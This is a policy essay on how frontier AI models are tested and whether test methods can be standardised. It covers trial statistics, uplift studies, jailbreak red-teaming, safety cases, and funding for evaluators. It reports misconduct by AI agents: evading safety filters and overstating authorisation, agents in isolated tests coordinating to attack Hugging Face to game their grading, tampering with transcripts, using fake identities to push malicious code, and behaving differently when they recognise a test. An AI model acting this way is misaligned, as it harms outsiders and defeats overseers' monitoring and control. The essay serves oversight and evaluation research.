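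Testers who follow the same procedure can disagree too. This model has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, so if two testers each run ten, there is a 48% chance that only one of them sees a break-in. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because even a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests.

The 92% figure depends on the attempts being independent. An average of 5% across 100 tasks could mean a 5% chance on each task, or certain success on five tasks and no chance on the other 95. With fifty attempts at each task, the model would solve about 92 tasks in the first case but only five in the second. A standard should therefore require testers to report the results for each task and the number of attempts.

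Testers can also draw out more ability by rewording prompts, training the model further on similar problems, or building scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. Removing safeguards can matter just as much. Anthropic ran several biology tests on an earlier, "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1 because refusals would have lowered the scores. The snapshot still refused sometimes. It also differed slightly from the model that went on sale, so Anthropic had to assume that the two had similar abilities.

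Thorough elicitation takes time. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a plan for three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests would take a few days, and a worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of tests with more human effort, then perhaps several weeks of work by experts. This saves effort, but if the quick tests miss an ability, nobody runs the slower ones that might have found it. The institute considered how far quick tests could replace slower ones an open question.

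### Uplift trials with people

A model that does well on virology questions may still be of little use to a beginner doing laboratory work. In an uplift trial, researchers measure the model's usefulness directly by giving it to one group, withholding it from a similar group, and comparing what the two groups achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

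Researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. The trial then ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

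The five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked their samples didn't know which group each came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

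Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The result is imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

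Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

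The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants did most of their work with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. A later model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles the AI group faced. Users may also become more skilled, and software can now connect models to laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

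The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate steps into one project. Only a new trial could show the net effect of these factors for current models, and trials are slow. This one was published six months after its last session, enough time for a developer to release one or two more frontier models.

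### Attacks on safeguards

To find out what an ordinary customer could get from a model, testers leave its safeguards on and try to defeat them. The developer first decides which requests the model should refuse. Specialists then look for ways past the safeguards, called jailbreaks, such as rewording a request or spreading it over a long conversation. They record how useful the answers are, how much effort each jailbreak took, and whether it works on other requests. The developer fixes the weaknesses and the specialists try again.

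In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. That result is more reassuring the harder people looked for one. A month of failed attempts by ten specialists is better evidence than an afternoon of failed attempts by one, so a standard would need to record the effort as well as the outcome. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, so the search continues after release.

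Testers need to try harmless requests too, since a model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of attacks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fable 5.1's hacking filters wrongly blocked requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic accepted the extra mistakes because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Whoever decides how strict a filter should be has to weigh the value of the blocked work against the danger.

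### Tests of the model's own conduct

A model may also do harm that nobody asked for. Developers test for this by putting the model in many simulated situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions, and using another AI system to grade the transcripts. They also monitor its ordinary work inside the company and study its internal activity for signs of deception. Good conduct in a simulation is less convincing if the model recognises that it is being tested.

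Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in Anthropic's automated audit. It more readily accepted users' unproven claims of authorisation, but was less likely than previous models to report falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company. In less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

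Even a low rate of misbehavior can matter for a widely used model. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 3,000 scenarios has a 74% chance of missing the problem, while a company that runs 10 million tasks should expect about 1,000 cases. Monitoring real use is therefore an important supplement to simulations, but it can find problems only after the model is in use.

Another result in the same card shows how freely a developer can interpret its own scores. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can set a score aside after seeing it.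 A standard could require developers to state such objections before the test.

### Protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring that protect the public version. To test weight security, an assessor first lists every place the company keeps a copy and every person and program that can read it. Specialists then try to reach the weights, perhaps starting from an ordinary employee's account, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

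Limits on outgoing data are a useful defence against theft of a model's weights because the files are so large. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company's systems raise an alarm at any transfer faster than 10 megabytes a second. A thief who stayed just under the limit would need about 56 hours to copy the files, which gives the company more than two days to catch the theft. At one gigabyte a second, the thief would need about 33 minutes.

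Anthropic's September card lists controls against weight theft among the protections for models that might help make known biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists weight security among the barriers to misbehaviour by models used inside the company. A model with access to the company's computers could try to copy its own weights elsewhere. Publishing a detailed assessment of weight security would help thieves, so outsiders will probably have to rely on an auditor who has seen the details. Outsiders could at least see from the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose how much that auditor had been able to check.

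### A release decision: Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released its next model, again in two forms. It had to decide whether the model had reached either of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Anthropic has treated its recent models as having reached CB-1, as a precaution. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the world-leading experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

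Nobody can test CB-2 directly without designing a weapon, so Anthropic used substitutes. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a difficult scientific problem. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

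- No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.
- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth one, said they could not have finished in time without the model.
- The model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that were barely relevant.

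The time saved almost doubled, which suggests the model was becoming a much better assistant. But its plans remained impractical and its scientific judgement poor, which suggests it could not yet replace a leading expert. Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses. That seems right because CB-2 is about replacing experts, but there is no formula for turning the scores into a verdict.

Expert ratings don't remove the need for judgement either. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. With so few experts, replacing one could noticeably change the result.

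Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agreed with the CB-2 decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The first complaint is easier to fix, because Anthropic could state beforehand, for example, that a feasibility score of 6 would lead to an independent review. Outsiders could then see whether the company had kept to that rule, though this would not prove that 6 was the right number.

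Anthropic wrote the threshold and made the decision itself. Its August report lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to its safety framework. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before release, but its agreement covered only the model's ability to do AI research. In June, Anthropic had described the biology decision for Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models.

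Despite the verdict, Anthropic restricted the release. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. These restrictions limit the harm if Anthropic was wrong about CB-2, as long as the safeguards hold and the company vets its customers well.

An outside reviewer can reach a different verdict from the company, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, partly because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models that existed in mid-July, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that those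 models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. Because that estimate is uncertain and close to the threshold, the verdict depends largely on who makes it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, point by point and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries later adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks. The AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

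The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not enable a novice to break into a hospital's network". Smaller claims support it, for example that the model's safeguards block requests for help with such an attack, that thieves cannot steal the weights, and that the company would notice an attack in time to stop it. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A reviewer might accept the test results for the safeguards but reject the claim about the weights, and would then know exactly what the developer had to fix.

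A safety case also shows how doubts combine, which a table of test scores does not. If a conclusion depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. Backup protections reduce the risk. If either of two safeguards would be enough and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%, provided they fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, the risk could be close to 10%.

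Anthropic's August report comes close to a safety case in its treatment of misaligned models. It makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that known forms of misalignment should cause little harm. It also lists reasons the argument might be wrong, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

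Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI developers have borrowed too little of the original method. In older industries, engineers build up the case throughout a system's life, so the argument affects the design. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. Frontier AI cases, by contrast, mostly justify a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

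A safety case can also become paperwork that confirms what the company already wants to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. The risk of empty paperwork seems greatest when the same company writes and approves the case. A regulator could require every case to address certain dangers but leave the argument to the developer, which would avoid fixing test methods in law. The regulator would then need reviewers who could spot a weak argument.

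### Who tests what, and what they publish

The main testers cover different ground:

| | Main subjects of testing | What they make public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Abilities, uplift, safeguards, conduct and their own security | System cards with many scores and some cut-offs |
| CAISI | Hacking, biological and chemical dangers | A draft guide to automated benchmarks from its parent agency, NIST |
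| UK AISI | Misuse, autonomous action, effects on society, and safeguards | Its general approach, and Inspect, the open-source software in which it writes its tests |
| METR | The ability to do AI research, and developers' arguments about risk | Summaries of its findings, with the names of many tasks |

An outsider could repeat only part of this work. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public could not use. Simula noted that this was common in the industry. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models and whether a model had seen test answers during training. The US government has been no more open about its newest tests. In August, the White House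 announced its framework for testing hacking abilities without releasing it.

Developers can also limit what outside evaluators publish. METR wrote the first draft of its summary on Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could only remove non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

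## Whether the test methods are ready to be standardised

Even if developers published all their evidence, outsiders would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough to write into a rule. Supporters of company leadership argue that immature methods should stay with the people who are improving them. But immaturity could equally be a reason for governments to pay for better methods, since a company has little reason to fund a test that might delay its own product. A third option is to standardise how testers run, supervise and report tests now, and set pass marks later. The evidence from 2026 mostly favours this option, although somebody still has to decide whether to release models in the meantime.

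### How quickly a test expires

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the strongest models apart. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if the bill specified a test that stayed useful for only 14 months, the test would be saturated before anyone was required to use it.

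Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated just as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from public release in April 2026, solved every capture-the-flag hacking puzzle in Cybench with one attempt at each, according to Failure First's analysis of the model's system card. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a regulator had set a limit of 50% on the Firefox test, the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have crossed it with no intermediate score as a warning.

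Harder tests help for a while. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with hardened defences and no planted route for an attacker to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

Once every new model can solve a hacking test, testers can no longer use it to rule out danger. This is a bigger problem than an outdated mathematics test, which is mainly a nuisance to people who rank models. A model that fails easy hacking puzzles is probably not a dangerous hacker, but one that solves them may or may not be, so testers need harder puzzles. A standard that set a fixed limit on scores in the old test would then either block every new model or go unenforced.

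A standard could therefore specify who replaces the tasks, how often, and how testers connect the new results to the old ones, but it should not name the tasks themselves. Testers could run the old and new versions on the same few models to see whether the change had altered the models' ranking, as happened when Anthropic updated its virology questions.

### Reasons to distrust a good result

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Failure First's summary of the Mythos Preview card puts unstated awareness of being tested at about 29%. A tester who read only the model's written reasoning would miss this awareness.

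Models can also find out a lot about who is testing them. In April, AISI (2026) described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators probably was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

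Making tests more realistic helps somewhat. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did with Petri, the Anthropic tool it was built on. AISI also compared the simulated work with records of its own staff's real use of Anthropic's coding agent, and two Claude models from late 2025 could still tell the two apart.

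Improved results are also hard to interpret when models can recognise tests. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during an AISI test in July, the institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained the change. Either would produce the same score, so a model that had learned to spot tests would pass as easily as one that had become safer.

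Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, and faulty tasks can do the same. Suppose mistakes make 10 of a test's 100 tasks impossible. A perfect model that doesn't cheat will score 90%, and a model that scores 95% must have cheated on at least five tasks. Testers could plant a few impossible tasks to catch cheating, but only in a very secure environment, because impossible tasks seem to encourage models to break the rules.

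Leaked test items can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. If a model can solve 40% of new hacking problems and was trained on the answers to 20 of the 100 in the test, it will score about 52%, which overstates the danger but does fairly little harm. A leak from a test of safeguards is worse, because a developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in the test while it still answered reworded versions. Keeping the items secret prevents this, but then a developer that disputes its score can't check the marking.

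Finally, a short test may be too unlike real use. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. The institute considers tests before release necessary but wants staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation to become the main controls.

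NIST (2026) supports part of this view with a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update the security of AI systems continuously. A standard that covered only the weeks before release would fit poorly with either recommendation.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%. After 300 trials with no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Across a million uses, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures.

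The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show it. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*:

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 100 |
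| 3 million | About one in a million | About 1 |

At $10 each, the trials in the last row would cost $30 million. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If a tester uses 30 situations and repeats each ten times, and the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30. The failure rate could then be as high as about 9.5%. The trials must also resemble real use, but attackers look for situations that the testers left out.

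Testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, a failure rate of about 2% is still possible after 300 trials that appear clean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a tester can miss something serious. After searching about 141,000 test transcripts, the company reported three cases in which its models had got into outsiders' systems. It had overlooked some transcripts, and found a fourth case in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

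Testers cannot realistically use direct trials to show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. If people use a model a billion times a year and the public will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that year, the model can fail no more than about once in a trillion uses. Showing this would take about three trillion trials without a failure. Testers can measure the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as how often an attacker gets past the safeguards, but estimating the total risk from those measurements requires assumptions that no test can fully check.

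Pass marks for common failures are much easier to verify. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, a sample of 1,000 will normally put the figure between about 3.6% and 6.4%. China sets pass marks of this kind for chatbots. A regulator might set them badly, but it can still check whether a company meets them.

### Two tests that went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

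Many of the agents had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic marking, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. This differs slightly from Hugging Face's account, in which the agents were after the answers. The agents expected the marking to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI had never set up that check. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined.

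A containment standard could address each of these faults by requiring testers to confirm that every task is solvable, isolate agents from one another as well as from the internet, and store records where the agents cannot change them. It could also require someone to watch the test as it runs, with the power to stop it. Such rules would reduce the danger, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

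The investigation was only partly independent. METR's team, which included a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during drafting. According to The Decoder, METR had called before the investigation for inquiries that also covered root causes and whether the developer's remedies would work. If a standard fixed the scope of an inquiry in advance, investigators would not have to negotiate it with the company they were investigating.

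The British government's test went wrong later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

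AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

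The counts also show that a clean record can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, about nine each if AISI divided the runs evenly. Nine clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

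In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. They advise testers to treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A reporting standard could require this, so that a developer could not leave out a bad result because the model thought it was in a simulation.

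AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is a good basis for a standard, but a hacking test with restricted internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do. The standard would therefore need to let testers open particular connections if they gave a reason and monitored those connections.

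A leading company and a leading government institute made similar mistakes within a month, and neither has a record that would justify letting it write the containment rules alone.

### What can be standardised now

Enough is known to write rules for at least five parts of testing:

- On reporting, testers could state which version of the model they used, which tools and safeguards it had, and every result, including those they later set aside.
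- On elicitation, they could record how many attempts they allowed, how many hours specialists worked and how much computing power they used. A standard could set a minimum for each.
- On containment, they could justify any outside connection, check that tasks are solvable, monitor the run and report escapes by a deadline.
- On statistics, they could give the range of failure rates consistent with their results and say how many of their trials were really independent.
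- On independence, they could disclose who paid for the test, who chose the questions and who could edit the findings.

These rules don't depend on knowing how much risk is acceptable, and they would still have been useful after Mythos Preview solved every puzzle in Cybench. They would need revision as models changed, but less often than the test tasks would.

Pass marks for rare catastrophes are not ready to be standardised, because trials cannot measure the risk and people disagree about how much of it to accept. Writing safety cases (arguments that a system is safe) into fixed rules would not solve either problem. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety cases into "hard standards", because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it.

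A regulator could still use a score to trigger further tests. For example, a model that broke into half of a set of realistic networks might have to undergo a month of testing by outsiders. A trigger can be somewhat wrong without doing much damage, since a false alarm usually causes only a month's delay. A pass mark is harder to get right, because a company will treat any passing score as permission to release the model.

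A weakness of process standards is that a developer could follow every rule, accurately report an alarming result and release the model anyway. Somebody would still need the power to stop the release, and would have to rely on judgement because there would be no settled limit. That makes it more important that the company selling the model does not make the decision.

Immature test methods are only a modest reason for companies to lead in setting the standards. Companies should help to write the rules for the testing process, since they run the most tests, but their own tests also become outdated. Immature methods are a stronger reason to spend public money on developing better ones. Every developer and government can use a better method once it exists, so no single company has much reason to pay the full cost of inventing it.

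### Work under way

Official work on test practice is roughly following this order, starting with process. In the United States, NIST's draft guide on automated benchmarks deals with procedure. In October, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency led the writing of new guidance on securing test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the most detailed federal guidance on the subject. The guidance is voluntary and also urges independent testing. Australia's government has also published guidance, titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

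The International Network finished its first guide to good practice in July, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on the 23rd. The guide advises testers to cut off internet access that a test doesn't need, but AISI had judged that one of its own tests needed it. On 25 July, agents in that test began using their access against outsiders. AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Testers can still make bad decisions when the written advice is good, which is a reason to have someone check how they apply it.

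Shared software may make testing consistent sooner than written standards do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. They think it could become the industry standard and lower costs for new testing firms. AISI could also help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. Using the same software makes results easier to compare and repeat, although two testers can still run different tasks on it.

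There is no date for turning good practice into formal standards. On 22 September, Britain's prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute plans to develop the practices with companies and with partners such as CAISI.

### Whether "standard" is the right word

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that talk of standards gives AI evaluations an authority they have not earned. In other industries, they say, experts agree on a standard before evaluators check whether a product meets it. In AI, a company or laboratory publishes an evaluation first, and policymakers treat it as though it were already an agreed standard. New benchmarks appear constantly, so developers can choose the ones that suit them.

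Abdu and Jacobs also worry about who gains influence. If a company's benchmark for election misinformation or child safety counts as a standard, its engineers start to look like experts on elections or children, and the choice of whose harm to measure looks like a technical detail. Companies can also benefit from calling the methods immature. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that testing for AI was "in its infancy" compared with testing for aircraft and cars, and asked for more money for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs see this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry expertise central to it.

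One reply is that standards cannot always come before testing. Before the summer of 2026, few people would have thought to write a rule about agents in separate tests leaving messages for one another. Testers had to make mistakes before anyone knew what the rule should cover. Process standards that required developers to name their tests before running them and publish every result would also limit the selective use of benchmarks. Some tests are less open to dispute than a measure of fairness because they have a clear outcome, such as whether a model gets into the practice network.

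Abdu and Jacobs agree that properly made standards, supported by good evaluations, should be part of the long-term governance of AI. They want the people affected and experts in the relevant harms to help decide what evaluations measure. But they doubt that making evaluations look more like standards would solve the problem, since it could strengthen the false impression that evaluations are neutral.

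Their objection is much more convincing for pass marks than for rules on containment or statistics. An engineer can show, without consulting the public, that a test environment leaks, but cannot show in the same way that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable. The objection also applies to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Abdu and Jacobs write that groups of private firms began setting their own technical standards around the 1980s and worked faster than the traditional bodies, partly by leaving out other interests. The International Organization for Standardization, by contrast, has rules for balanced representation and for dealing with opposing views. If three companies wrote the rules for testing their own models without similar procedures, the result would be closer to company policy than to a standard.

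## Who has the expertise, access and money to test

Even a well-written rule on containment or statistics needs people who can apply it to a real model and notice when others apply it badly. The White House thinks most of these people work for the developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports one official's view that companies have the most expertise in AI and that the leading ones should agree on what they want.

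The official is probably right about where most of the specialists work. But letting companies set the standards alone would be justified only if outsiders knew too little to write or check them, and recent work by outsiders makes that hard to believe. The US government's testers are short of money, and nearly all outsiders lack a right to access the models.

### What small outside teams have found

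Developers can test on a scale that outsiders can't match. When Anthropic searched its records for agents that had broken out of tests, Claude reviewed 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. Thirty people, about the whole staff of CAISI, would need almost three years to read that many if each person read one a minute.

Outside groups have nevertheless needed very few people to find faults. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring system.

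They have also found faults in a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

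None of this required knowledge that only a developer could have, although it did require the developer's permission. Someone who can see that a survey is too small can also help write a rule on survey sizes.

### CAISI's budget and Britain's

The published figures for CAISI's funding cover different periods. Sexton cites $15 million, which Axios calls the office's current operational budget, meaning one year's funding. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, gives about $30 million, which is the total since 2024 and averages roughly $12 million a year. CAISI has about 30 staff, so the $15 million budget comes to around $500,000 per person, which has to cover computing power and security as well as salaries.

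The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do its part in Trump's AI action plan. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, want at least $100 million. The original draft of the Great American AI Act also called for at least that much. Either sum is five to seven times CAISI's current budget.

CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations. Even if all its spending since 2024 had gone to them, they would have cost at most about $750,000 each on average. The total doesn't show how thorough they were, since a few days of automated tests and a study lasting months could each count as one evaluation. Deep investigations are expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits to investigate OpenAI's agents. CAISI's annual budget would cover the computing for about 37 investigations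 on that scale, with nothing left for staff.

Rasser puts CAISI's funding at roughly a tenth of what UK AISI spends. If that ratio covers the same period, UK AISI has spent about $300 million since 2024, or around $120 million a year. This rough figure suggests that CAISI could still have less money than UK AISI if Congress adopted either proposal.

Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that British funding allowed UK AISI to hire leading researchers from Google DeepMind and other companies and to evaluate more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let people use the model to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge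 its safety. Within a week, the institute published a warning about the model's ability to hack critical infrastructure.

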